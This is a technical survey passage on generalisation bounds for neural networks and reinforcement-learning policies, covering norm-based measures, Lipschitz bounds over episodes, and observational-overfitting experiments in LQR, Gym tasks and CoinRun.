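Each input in the example has a few informative coordinates and a very large number of noisy ones. A linear classifier labels inputs by the sign of its score, and one step of training gives it weights that fit both the signal and the noise in the training set. A score here is positive when it favours the correct label. On a training input, the signal contributes 4 and the memorised noise about 32, for a total of about 36. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the training noise and contributes almost nothing, so the score is near 4 and the label is still correct.

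Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the scores to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, so a uniform bound cannot exclude it as unlikely. The bound must therefore hold for a classifier that has almost no true error but an error of 1 on the reversed dataset, which means the bound must be close to 1.

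They found the same behaviour in a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer, and they conjecture that it is typical of deep networks. The proof covers bounds that limit the difference between training and true error in both directions, as existing techniques do. It leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as an L2 penalty.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with more than 10,000 networks and over 40 measures. Their main set covered 2,187 combinations of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, all trained on CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network at the same low loss, so that differences in fit would not explain differences in the generalisation gap.

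The table shows how well some measures ranked the networks by their gaps. A rank correlation of 1 means the measure put every pair of networks in the right order, and −1 means every pair was in the wrong order.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.91 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 | 0.53 |
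| Size of weights | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The path norm combines the products of weights along every path through the network. Sharpness reflects how small a change to the weights can spoil the fit to the training data.

Networks with a higher spectral bound tended to have smaller gaps. This is consistent with the theorem, since a valid upper limit can still rank networks in the wrong order. It is also consistent with the AlexNet result, which compared correct labels with random ones. The spectral bound can help detect that a task has become impossible to learn, yet fail to show which of two sensible networks will generalise better on the same task. It is least reliable for comparing networks of different depths, perhaps because each extra layer adds a factor to the product.

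Even the better measures were unreliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same set, and for each one found at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), the older norm-based bounds are still generally vacuous, and some cannot be calculated because they contain unknown constants. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also describes them as generally vacuous for networks with more weights than training examples.

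Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed how easily the path norm, one of the better measures in the table, can change. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on small pictures of clothing. The path norm was around 10⁵ for the smallest training sets with one common optimiser and near 10⁻¹ with another, although the test error barely changed. Part of the reason is that many modern networks rescale their own features, so weights can grow by orders of magnitude without affecting any prediction.

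Some newer bounds fall below 1. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, apply a path norm to the distance between the hidden weights and their random starting values. This distance is often much smaller than the weights. Their bound depends only logarithmically on the width, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

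Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the product in deep networks by measuring how many directions the features in each layer really use. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

√( Σᵢ (dᵢ + dᵢ₋₁) kᵢ₋₁ / n ),

where dᵢ is the number of units in layer i and kᵢ₋₁ is the effective number of directions that the features entering it occupy. For the ten-layer example, this gives 2 if the features use all 100 directions and 0.45 if they use five. Li and Xu report guarantees that are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones. However, calculating the bound from the training data alone requires an extra condition, and when that condition holds is an open problem.

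*From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) uses differential privacy to obtain non-vacuous bounds for deep networks on handwritten digits, without norm products or network compression. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single example can have much influence on the result.

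## How the bound grows over an episode

When an agent plays a level, an error at one step becomes part of the input to every later step. Wang and colleagues worked out how this affects a Lipschitz-based bound. They first needed a distribution of samples that stays fixed while the policy changes.

### Noise drawn before the episode

Chance enters an episode through the starting state and through each transition to a new state. A program normally draws random numbers as it needs them, so the distribution of episodes depends on the policy. Under reparameterisation, the program draws all the random numbers ξ₀, ξ₁, …, ξ_T before the episode begins. The starting state is a fixed function of ξ₀, and each later state is

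s_(t+1) = F(s_t, π(s_t), ξ_t),

where F is also fixed. Suppose an action moves a character forward with probability 1/3. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 in advance and moves the character if the number is at most 1/3. Any policy that takes this action in the same state at the same step gets the same result.

The n noise sequences now play the part of n photographs. Their distribution does not depend on the policy, and an experimenter can score every policy on the same n sequences. The classification argument then applies to returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

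|average return over the n episodes − expected return| ≤ Rad + O(c√(ln(1/δ)/n)),

where c is the width of the range of possible returns and Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the returns.

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *PEGASUS*, a conference paper from 2000, Ng and Jordan (2013) searched for good policies using noise drawn in advance. They also proved that fixing the noise is not enough for a guarantee. In their counterexample, the agent chooses among infinitely many actions, each of which earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has an expected return of 0. A random number between 0 and 1 determines the reward, and each action loses on its own set of numbers, which covers half the interval. For any finite number of draws, some action's losing set contains none of them. That action earns 1 in every training episode, so the gap is 1 for any n.

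A useful theorem therefore has to limit how much returns can differ between policies. Wang and colleagues do this by assuming smoothness.

### Episodes or levels as samples

Wang and colleagues bound the gap by the sum of two errors. The intrinsic error is the difference between the average return over the n training episodes and the expected return in the training environment. The external error is the difference between the expected returns in the training and test environments.

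If CoinRun's gap is mostly external, as Wang and colleagues hold, the training environment consists of the training levels, and n is the number of episodes played on them. The intrinsic error may then be small. But the bound on the external error is useful only if the new levels differ little from the training levels at every step, and two levels from CoinRun's generator can have completely different obstacles.

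Song and colleagues instead treat the level parameters, such as the seed, as the noise. Each level is then one sample, n is the number of levels, and the gap on held-out levels is entirely intrinsic. This matches how experimenters draw levels, and it makes the theorem applicable to new ones.

Replaying the same levels does not count as more data. Suppose a fixed policy always reaches the coin on 80 per cent of levels and never reaches it on the rest. If the coin is worth 10, the policy's average return over 200 random levels has a standard error of 0.28. Playing each of those levels a thousand times leaves the standard error unchanged, because the uncertainty comes from which levels the experimenter drew.

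When the samples are levels, the Rademacher complexity depends on how well policies can distinguish between levels. To match random signs, a policy has to do well on the levels marked + and badly on those marked −. Song and colleagues note that the complexity is zero if all policies get the same constant return on every level. If each policy had its own constant return between 0 and 10, the complexity for 200 levels would be only about 0.3, however many weights the policies had and however sharply they reacted to a saw.

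The complexity is hard to calculate for a real network, so Wang and colleagues bound it using the Lipschitz constant of the return. This is a much cruder measure because it counts every kind of sensitivity.

### From one step to a hundred

The derivation uses five constants:

- L_t1 limits how much the next state changes per unit of change in the current state.
- L_t2 limits how much the next state changes per unit of change in the action.
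- L_π1 limits how much the action changes per unit of change in the state.
- L_π2 limits how much the action changes per unit of change in the policy's weights.
- L_r limits how much the reward changes per unit of change in the state.

Take two policies whose weights are a distance Δ apart, and let both play with the same noise. Let d_t be the distance between their states at step t. Their actions at that step differ by at most L_π1 d_t + L_π2 Δ, partly because the states differ and partly because the weights do. The distance at the next step is therefore

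d_(t+1) ≤ L_t1 d_t + L_t2 (L_π1 d_t + L_π2 Δ) = ν d_t + L_t2 L_π2 Δ,

with ν = L_t1 + L_t2 L_π1. Each step multiplies the existing difference by up to ν and adds a new one. Both policies start in the same state, so d₀ = 0 and

d_t ≤ L_t2 L_π2 Δ (1 + ν + … + ν^(t−1)) = L_t2 L_π2 Δ (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1).

The rewards at step t differ by at most L_r d_t. Adding up the discounted differences shows that the return changes by at most βΔ, where

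β = L_r L_t2 L_π2 Σ γ^t (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1),

and the sum runs from t = 0 to T. At ν = 1 the fraction becomes t.

If the policy has m weights and its weight vector has length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is of order β√(m/n). The table uses γ = 1 and T = 100, and sets the three leading constants to 1. Its last column is for m = 600,000, roughly the number of weights in IMPALA-CNN, with the hidden constant in the penalty also set to 1.

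| ν | Largest state difference at step 100, per unit of Δ | β | Episodes for a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 910 | 5.0 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 | 100 | 5,050 | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 1.05 | 2,610 | 52,800 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |

A penalty of 1 is a strict target if returns can be large. If the reward at each step could be anywhere from 0 to 1, returns could reach 101, and at ν = 1 the penalty would fall below 101 after about 1.5 billion episodes. But Procgen's easy protocol has 200 levels, and with n = 200 the penalty would be 55 even if β were only 1.

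The bound multiplies by ν at almost every step, and ν includes the policy's Lipschitz constant. In the previous section's ten-layer example, the product of the spectral norms was 1,024, and a classification bound includes that factor once. If a policy has a Lipschitz constant of 1,024 and L_t1 = L_t2 = 1, then ν = 1,025 and β is about 10²⁹⁸.

The derivation also assumes that the policy's sensitivity to the state always increases differences between states, although a good controller often uses that sensitivity to reduce them. Suppose the state is a single number s, the next state is s + a, and the policy chooses a = −0.5s. Any difference between two states then halves at every step. But L_t1 = 1, L_t2 = 1 and L_π1 = 0.5, so ν = 1.5, and the bound allows a difference in the starting state to grow by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 steps.

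### A tighter bound from the same assumptions

The form of the penalty accounts for part of the very large episode count. In a theorem that also assumes Lipschitz dynamics and rewards, Ng and Jordan showed that the number of episodes needs to grow only polynomially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the logarithms of the Lipschitz constants.

A simpler argument, which applies the union bound to a cover as in classification, shows why a logarithm is enough. At most (3β/ε)^m weight settings are needed to put every policy within ε of one setting's return on every noise sequence. The gap is then at most

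2ε + c√((m ln(3β/ε) + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

With returns between 0 and 10, ε = 0.1 and β = 5,050, this penalty falls to 1 at about 560 million episodes, compared with 15 trillion for the earlier penalty. Raising ν from 1 to 1.05 increases the number of episodes needed by about 20 per cent, whereas under β√(m/n) the same change makes it more than a hundred times larger. With the new penalty, even β = 10²⁹⁸ would increase the number needed only about 58-fold.

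The guarantee is vacuous partly because errors compound over time, but the 600,000 weights would make it vacuous for 200 levels even without this compounding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not explain why networks with very many weights can generalise. They suggest compressing the policy into a smaller one, as some classification bounds do, but leave open whether this works in reinforcement learning.

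### Where games break the assumptions

These calculations are based on an assumption that favours the theorem, namely that the five constants exist and are moderate. That assumption is usually false in a platform game.

The first difficulty is that a game offers a fixed list of actions. Under greedy play, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can switch the chosen action from running to jumping, so no finite L_π2 exists. Sampling the actions does not remove this problem once the random numbers are fixed. For example, a program might draw a number and jump whenever it is below the policy's jump probability. If the number is 0.505, raising that probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the action. The return averaged over all possible draws changes smoothly with the probability, but the derivation compares two policies under the same draw.

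Contact with an obstacle has the same effect on the dynamics. One character can clear a saw while another, one pixel away, dies on it. The difference between their next states does not shrink as the characters get closer. The reward for reaching the coin is also all or nothing. Ng and Jordan show that some jumps in the reward are harmless if the agent's possible states are spread out enough that few lie near the boundary, but that is an extra assumption about the game.

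The distance between two frames is also a poor measure of how similar the situations are. A CoinRun frame contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values. If each is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it a distance of 11.1 without changing the right action. Painting a white 4 × 4 pixel saw on a black background moves it only 6.9, but the character may then have to jump.

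For a game with a finite list of states, Wang and colleagues choose the next state by adding random noise to the logarithm of each state's probability and taking the state with the highest total. A softmax function can approximate this hard choice smoothly by giving every state a weight, with a temperature parameter that controls how evenly it spreads the weights. But the approximation becomes accurate only as the temperature approaches zero, and its Lipschitz constant then grows without limit. Wang and colleagues say that their smoothness theorem does not apply to environments with discrete states.

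Some guarantees are still possible with discrete actions. Ng and Jordan give one for two actions that requires no smoothness condition, and they extend it to any finite number of actions. The number of episodes required depends on the policy class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. It does not depend on the game's complexity. The dependence on VC dimension is a problem for ordinary networks because they are very flexible, as the agents that fitted random rewards on 1,000 mazes showed.

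### Changes in the starting state and in the dynamics

The same recursion bounds the external error. Suppose every starting state in the test environment is at most ε from its counterpart in training. That difference can grow by a factor of ν at each step, so the expected return changes by at most

L_r ε Σ γ^t ν^t.

Suppose instead that the dynamics change, so that each transition lands up to ζ away from where it would have landed in training. The environment then adds a new difference at every step, and the limit is

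L_r ζ Σ γ^t (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1).

For T = 100, γ = 1 and L_r = 1, the effects per unit of change are as follows.

| ν | Changed starting state | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 910 |
| 1 | 101 | 5,050 |
| 1.05 | 2,740 | 52,800 |

Wang and colleagues state that the bound is larger for changed dynamics than for a changed starting state whenever ν exceeds 1, but their formulas support this only up to about ν = 2. Above that, a difference in the starting state grows so fast that, because it begins growing one step earlier, it outweighs the combined effect of all the differences that changed dynamics add later.

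Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a similar split. They add up the value an agent loses at each step by not taking the best action, then bound how much this total can differ between training and deployment. For an episode of H steps, a change in the starting states adds a term proportional to H to the bound, and a change in the dynamics adds one proportional to H², much as in the ν = 1 row above. The formula has no exponential term, but exponential growth may be hidden in the constants. One constant measures how strongly a change in the dynamics alters the states the agent visits, and it can itself grow with H.

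Their intrinsic bound also includes the term L_Π H√(2 ln|A|), where |A| is the number of actions and L_Π measures how strongly the policy affects which states the agent visits. This term does not depend on the number of training episodes, so more data cannot bring the bound to zero. The proof assumes that episodes are independent, but in ordinary training the policy used in each episode depends on the results of earlier ones.

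Qian and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions in two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. As predicted, regularisation and more varied training environments helped, and changes to the environment hurt. However, many other explanations of overfitting predict the same effects.

### Testing the bound in a smooth simulation

Wang and colleagues also ran simulations in which their assumptions were much more plausible. The next state was a sum of the current state, the action and the noise, each multiplied by a fixed random matrix. They used 128 episodes of 128 steps for training and the same number for testing. Since they knew the dynamics, they could optimise the policy without estimating how its actions affected the reward.

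The policy network ended in a softmax that divided its scores by a temperature τ. A higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the scores. Wang and colleagues used the product of all the layers' Frobenius norms, divided by τ, as a proxy for the policy's Lipschitz constant.

| Temperature | Norm proxy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.20 × 10⁶ | 0.554 |
| 0.01 | 4.46 × 10⁵ | 0.494 |
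| 0.1 | 1.74 × 10⁵ | 0.482 |
| 1 | 8.83 × 10⁴ | 0.478 |
| 10 | 5.06 × 10⁴ | 0.479 |
| 100 | 4.77 × 10⁴ | 0.468 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 × 10⁴ | 0.471 |

The smoother policies had smaller gaps, as the theory predicts. (The paper's text states the effect of temperature backwards, but its table is clear.) But the proxy fell by a factor of 67 and the gap by only 15 per cent, mostly between the first two rows of the table. If the proxy were the true constant and dominated ν, β would have shrunk by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

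Training also undid most of the intended smoothing. The millionfold rise in temperature would have divided the proxy by a million if the weights had stayed the same size, but the product of the norms grew about 15,000-fold. Setting a temperature therefore does not control a network's Lipschitz constant unless something also limits its weights.

Smoothing the environment had even less effect. When Wang and colleagues made the transitions less sensitive to the state, the gap fell from 0.632 to 0.590. When they made the transitions less sensitive to the action, it fell from 0.612 to 0.594.

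The number of weights mattered more. Averaged over 100 trials, the gap was 0.204 with 65,600 weights and 0.418 with 1.1 million. The gap doubled over that range, while the bound's factor of √m would have quadrupled. In CoinRun, by contrast, the larger IMPALA-CNN had a smaller gap than the three-layer network.

The contrast between the two kinds of environmental change was much clearer:

| Size of change | Gap, changed starting state | Gap, changed dynamics |
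|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 451 |
| 100 | 0.659 | 8,260 |
| 1,000 | 0.532 | 73,300 |

Changing the starting state had no consistent effect on the gap, while changing the dynamics greatly increased it. In this experiment, the theory correctly predicted which change would increase the gap more. It was much less useful for predicting the gap between training and test episodes from the same environment.

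### When smooth steps give a smooth return

This theory is more likely to apply to robots and other physical systems than to platform games, because small changes in force usually cause small changes in movement. But the return can fail to be smooth even when every step is. In an endless episode, the sum in β is finite only if γν is below 1, and it then equals γ/((1 − γ)(1 − γν)). With γ = 0.999, ν must be below about 1.001 for the sum to be finite.

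Since ν can greatly overstate how fast states diverge, a sharper test uses the actual rate. The long-run rate is the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, where small differences between states grow roughly as e^(λt). *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an earlier proof that smooth dynamics and rewards guarantee a Lipschitz return only if λ is below −ln γ, about 0.001 for γ = 0.999. Above that threshold, the return can be a fractal function of the policy's weights, fluctuating at every scale.

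*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) traces this to trajectories that diverge exponentially but remain within a bounded region, which can happen even in a deterministic environment. Above the threshold, the bound on the change in return weakens from a multiple of Δ to a multiple of Δ^α, with α = −ln γ/λ. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller change in return requires a change in the weights about nine billion times smaller.

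A stabilising policy can keep λ low, and good controllers are often stabilising. Ng and Jordan trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal a kilometre away, using 30 noise sequences and a policy with 30 weights. Ten trained policies each made 50 test rides, and the longest of the 500 routes was about 1.07 km. An earlier method had typically taken about 7 km. With m = n = 30, the penalty β√(m/n) equals β, which would be far too large to predict this result.

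### Distracting backgrounds and new physical parameters

Two later studies use smoothness to analyse changes not seen in training. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) consider agents that control simulated robots from images. An encoder φ turns each image into a shorter list of features, which the policy acts on. The background is plain during training, but at test time it may be a moving video, or the colours may change. This is an out-of-distribution test rather than a test on held-out levels.

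The growth factor becomes ν = L_t1 + L_t2 L_π1 L_φ, where L_φ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The bound keeps the earlier terms for changed starting states and dynamics, and adds

L_r2 L_π1 ϱ (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ).

Here L_r2 limits how much the reward changes with the action, and ϱ is the furthest a distraction can move the features of any image. A designer usually can't change the physics, so Lyu and colleagues recommend reducing ϱ.

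The new term does not contain ν, so it may understate the harm distractions do. The proof compares the actions with and without a distraction along the same sequence of states, but in a real test, a distracted action changes the next state. In the earlier recursion, this effect adds at most L_t2 L_π1 ϱ to the state difference at every step, and these differences compound as they do when the dynamics change.

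In experiments with six algorithms, again using fixed trajectories of 1,000 steps each, those known to cope well with distractions generally had smaller changes in both features and actions. DrQ, which relies on simple image augmentation and often fails under distraction, generally showed the largest changes. PIE-G, whose encoder was pre-trained on photographs, showed much smaller changes on most tasks.

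There were exceptions, such as a task where the robot only had to stay standing, in which some distractions changed DrQ's features less than PIE-G's but its actions more. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the change in actions is the better measure because it reflects both the encoder and the policy. It can also be compared across networks that represent images in different ways.

Lyu and colleagues also checked the policies' smoothness by sampling 10,000 pairs of states and finding the largest ratio of squared action change to squared feature change. On test images in a walking task, the largest ratio was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G, which correspond to Lipschitz constants of at least 4.9 and 2.8. These numbers help compare the two policies, but they don't show that a finite constant exists, because any finite sample has a largest ratio. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt events,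 such as a robot falling, can break their assumptions, and that their benchmark often does not meet the conditions for reparameterisation.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses smoothness to improve training as well as to analyse it. A context is a set of physical parameters or goals, such as the strength of gravity or a target speed. The method takes an experience from one context and uses the derivatives of the dynamics and the reward to estimate what would have happened in a slightly different context. The agent then trains on these estimates without visiting the new context.

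For a fixed policy, the error in the estimated action values grows with the square of the distance between the contexts, so halving the distance cuts the error bound to a quarter. A small grid experiment with a varying chance of slipping confirmed this rate. The theorem requires roughly

γ < 1/(L_T(1 + L_π)),

where L_T and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. If the dynamics are equally sensitive to states and actions, this is the same condition as γν < 1. At γ = 0.99, L_T(1 + L_π) has to be below about 1.01.

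Chapman and colleagues compared their method, which uses estimated experience, with ordinary training in one context and with training on real experience from nearby contexts. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target torque, both their method and training on nearby contexts consistently beat ordinary training. For target torques above 0.6, their method sometimes did much better than training on real experience. With a simulated cheetah that had to run at different speeds, the two methods performed similarly and beat ordinary training at most speeds, but ordinary training was best above 2.6. With an ant that had to walk in different directions, their method matched training on nearby contexts for most directions and did worse for some.

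The method requires the context and the relevant derivatives, which is realistic for a simulator with known equations. A slight increase in gravity, for example, usually changes the resulting movement only slightly. A level seed has no comparable derivative. In CoinRun, the level from seed 101 does not lie between those from seeds 100 and 102, so an agent cannot extrapolate its experience from one seed's level to the next.

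## Norm and margin measures tested on trained policies

Song and colleagues tested whether the norm-based measures from classification can at least rank policies by their generalisation gaps. They measured the gaps in a control problem simple enough for the theory to apply, then in simulated robots and CoinRun. Larger networks often generalised better, although most of the measures predicted they would generalise worse.

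### One task with a different view in each level

CoinRun levels differ in both obstacles and backgrounds, so a gap between them can have several causes. To isolate observational overfitting, such as an agent's reliance on the timer in Sonic, Song and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only what the agent observes.

Every level has the same states, actions, rewards and transition rules. In level θ, an agent in state s observes

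φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f is the same in every level and stands for features that always matter, such as the positions of the character and the monsters. The function g_θ is new in each level and stands for things like clouds and textures. The function h combines the two, and in these experiments it does so by placing them side by side.

Both parts depend on the state, so an agent that trains on one level can learn to act from either, but only f is useful on other levels. A policy that ignores g earns the same return on every level, so it has no generalisation gap. A single policy is optimal on all levels, so the construction satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. Any gap therefore comes from what the agent learned.

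Penalising the first-layer weights applied to g would largely solve the problem, and Song and colleagues confirmed that such penalties shrink the gap. They were more interested in implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to find simpler solutions without any penalty, so they kept the training settings fixed and varied only the network.

### A linear policy with 1,000 noise dimensions

The simplest version uses a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The state s is a list of numbers, and the next state is As + Ba, where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. At each step the agent receives a penalty equal to the sum of the squared entries of the state and the action, so it has to bring the state close to zero without using large actions.

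With the published settings, the state shrinks by only 1 per cent per step if the agent does nothing. The cost of never acting is about 50 times the squared length of the starting state, compared with about 1.6 times for the best policy.

The agent observes the state only through 100 signal numbers, which are the same function of the state in every level, and 1,000 noise numbers, which are a different random function of it in each level. Either set alone is enough to determine the state. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation to give the action. The best policy over all levels puts zero weight on the noise, but on a single level a policy that takes 70 per cent of its action from the signal and 30 per cent from the noise does just as well.

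This problem suits the theory well. A program can calculate the cost and its derivatives exactly, so the results contain no sampling noise. The cost is not convex in the policy, but every local minimum is global. The cost is also smooth as long as the policy keeps the system stable and the policy's norm stays below a limit. A small change to K then changes the cost at most proportionally, a condition that platform games violate.

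A linear policy can also be given more weights without changing what it can represent. Replacing its matrix K with a product K₀K₁…K_j adds weights, but the product is still a single matrix, so any effect on the generalisation gap must come from how training proceeds.

Song and colleagues added layers of 100 by 100 weights and, separately, widened a policy with two layers. Both changes reduced the generalisation gap and the spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms of the combined matrix K. The nuclear norm is the sum of the factors by which a matrix stretches each of its perpendicular directions. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, found a simpler policy when it had more weights to adjust.

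Depth may not be the only cause. Each layer initially at least halved the length of its input, so a policy with more layers also started closer to zero. The starting point can affect which of many equally good solutions gradient descent finds.

The gap grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of noise dimensions, so four times as many dimensions would roughly double it.

### The measures that failed

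The classification bounds contain a product of the layers' norms and a sum that accounts for the number and spread of the weights. For the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, the sum is

Σᵢ ‖Kᵢ‖_F² / ‖Kᵢ‖_σ².

Every term is at least 1, so extra layers tend to increase the sum. For example, a 100 by 100 identity matrix leaves its input unchanged, so inserting one as a layer affects neither the policy's behaviour nor the product of spectral norms. But it adds 100 to the sum, so the bound grows although the generalisation gap stays the same.

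In the LQR experiments the gap shrank as layers were added, so the error was worse than this. Song and colleagues found that none of these measures explained the effect of depth:

- The product of spectral norms already diverged at two layers.
- The sums from the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues grew too quickly.
- The product of Frobenius norms did not work, although it does for the depth of classifiers.
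- The Fisher–Rao norm, which reflects how sensitive a network's output is to its weights, also works for the depth of classifiers but did not work here.

Song and colleagues found that the product of nuclear norms was the only product that tracked the generalisation gap as width varied. The products of spectral and Frobenius norms did not, and the sums of norms again grew too quickly.

They have no explanation for the nuclear norm's success. In matrix completion (filling in a table's missing entries), adding layers tends to produce low-rank matrices, which usually have a small nuclear norm. The LQR policies showed no such tendency as depth increased. Because several measures were tested, one success is also weak evidence that the same measure would work elsewhere.

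### A policy with a smaller norm and a larger gap

The norm of the combined matrix K fell along with the gap, but it can still fail as a measure of the gap, as a product over layers can. The calculation below shows this using the paper's one-step setup, though the calculation itself is not in the paper.

Let the state s be a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent takes one action a, the next state is s + a, and the cost is half the average of (s + a)². The best action is a = −s, which gives a cost of 0. Doing nothing (a = 0) gives a cost of 0.5.

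On level i, the agent observes the signal s and a noise vector s·wᵢ, where wᵢ is a direction of length 1. The n training levels have perpendicular noise directions. A policy with weight c on the signal and weights v on the noise takes the action −(c + v·wᵢ)s, so its cost on level i is

½(1 − c − v·wᵢ)².

Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and can only add multiples of the training observations. All training levels have the same influence, so the policy ends up with the same weight b on each of the n noise directions. Each level also adds b to the signal weight, which becomes nb. The training cost is zero when nb + b = 1, so b = 1/(n + 1).

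The policy therefore has a weight of n/(n + 1) on the signal, and its squared norm is n²/(n + 1)² + n/(n + 1)² = n/(n + 1). On a new level whose noise is perpendicular to all the training noise, only the signal weight helps, so the cost is 1/(2(n + 1)²).

| Policy | Weight on signal | Norm | Training cost | Cost on a new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 training level | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.125 |
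| 4 training levels | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 9 training levels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Perfect policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The norm here is the policy's exact Lipschitz constant, not a looser bound found by multiplying the norms of its layers. Even so, the smoothest policy that fits the training levels has the largest generalisation gap, and the perfect policy has the largest norm, because using both the signal and the noise takes less total weight than using the signal alone.

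A large norm can also accompany poor generalisation. A theorem by Song and colleagues covers random starting weights, and gradient descent cannot remove these in directions that no training level uses. With one training level, 1,000 noise dimensions and starting weights of variance 1, the policy has a norm of about 32 and an expected cost of about 0.875 on a new level, which is worse than never acting. Reducing the norm to 0.71 lowers the cost to 0.125, but reaching a cost of zero then requires a larger norm.

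This flaw also affects ordinary regression. The example has one step, no exploration and no compounding errors, so the task is just to find weights that map the inputs (1, wᵢ) to the target 1. Song and colleagues point out that a regression with more input dimensions than examples can have many solutions that fit the examples perfectly, and that gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Whether that solution generalises depends on whether the useful features are also the ones that fit the targets with the smallest weights.

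The gap grows with the number of noise dimensions in the full LQR but not in the one-step problem. Song and colleagues suspect that the full problem's non-convex cost leads gradient descent to worse solutions when there is more noise.

### Simulated robots and artificial images

Song and colleagues next applied the same construction to standard control tasks from the Gym library, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated swimmer move. They trained the agents with PPO on ten levels. Each observation had 30 numbers shared across levels and 100 that depended on the level. A network with two ReLU layers of 128 units improved substantially on new levels in the pole and swimmer tasks, but not in some of the others. The observation scheme was the same for every task, so the task itself must affect how well policies generalise.

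The effect of network size depended on the activation function. Adding layers with tanh activations, which squash each value to between −1 and 1, improved generalisation in the pole task, as did widening ReLU layers in the swimmer task. Tanh generally led to better generalisation than ReLU, but the learning signal can become too weak as it passes back through many tanh layers, and deep tanh networks trained poorly in tasks such as a simulated cheetah. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made deep ReLU networks easier to train and improved their generalisation.

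To test convolutional networks, Song and colleagues turned the state into an artificial 84-by-84-pixel image. A fixed random network generated one half of the image, and a random network specific to the level generated the other. They compared NatureCNN (about 600,000 weights), IMPALA-CNN (about 622,000) and a larger IMPALA network (about 823,000). On new levels the largest did best and NatureCNN worst, the same order as in CoinRun. The images contained no characters or platforms, so the larger networks' advantage does not depend on being especially suited to game graphics.

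A further test removed the shared half of the image. The agent could then succeed only by memorising how each training level displayed the state. In the swimmer task, NatureCNN memorised best and the large IMPALA network worst. With an LQR as the underlying task, the limits were sharper:

| Network | Levels it could memorise | Levels it could not |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 2 | 5 |
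| Large IMPALA | none tested | 2 |

The network with the most weights memorised the least, and Song and colleagues suggest that its extra residual layers act as an implicit regulariser. In the maze experiments described earlier, by contrast, larger convolutional networks fitted random rewards better. The large network may still have the capacity to memorise two levels but learn such a mapping slowly.

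### Larger networks in CoinRun

In CoinRun the obstacles change from level to level, so f and g are no longer cleanly separated. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designed to classify photographs, on 100 levels. The coin is worth 10, and the table gives returns rounded to the nearest 0.5.

| Network | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
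| Inception-v4, ShakeShake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-152, MobileNet-v1, MobileNet-v2, large IMPALA with batch normalisation | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| NASNet-CIFAR | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| AlexNet-v2, CifarNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-A, VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational memory core | 9.0 | 2.5 |

Thirteen networks reached 10.0 on the training levels, but their test scores ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. Training return therefore does not help in choosing among them. The lowest scores are close to the return from random play in Procgen's later version of the game.

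Depth alone does not explain the ranking either, since the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The relational memory core, which relies on attention between pixels instead of convolutions, did worst. Song and colleagues conclude that the right convolutional design accounts for a large part of generalisation in this game.

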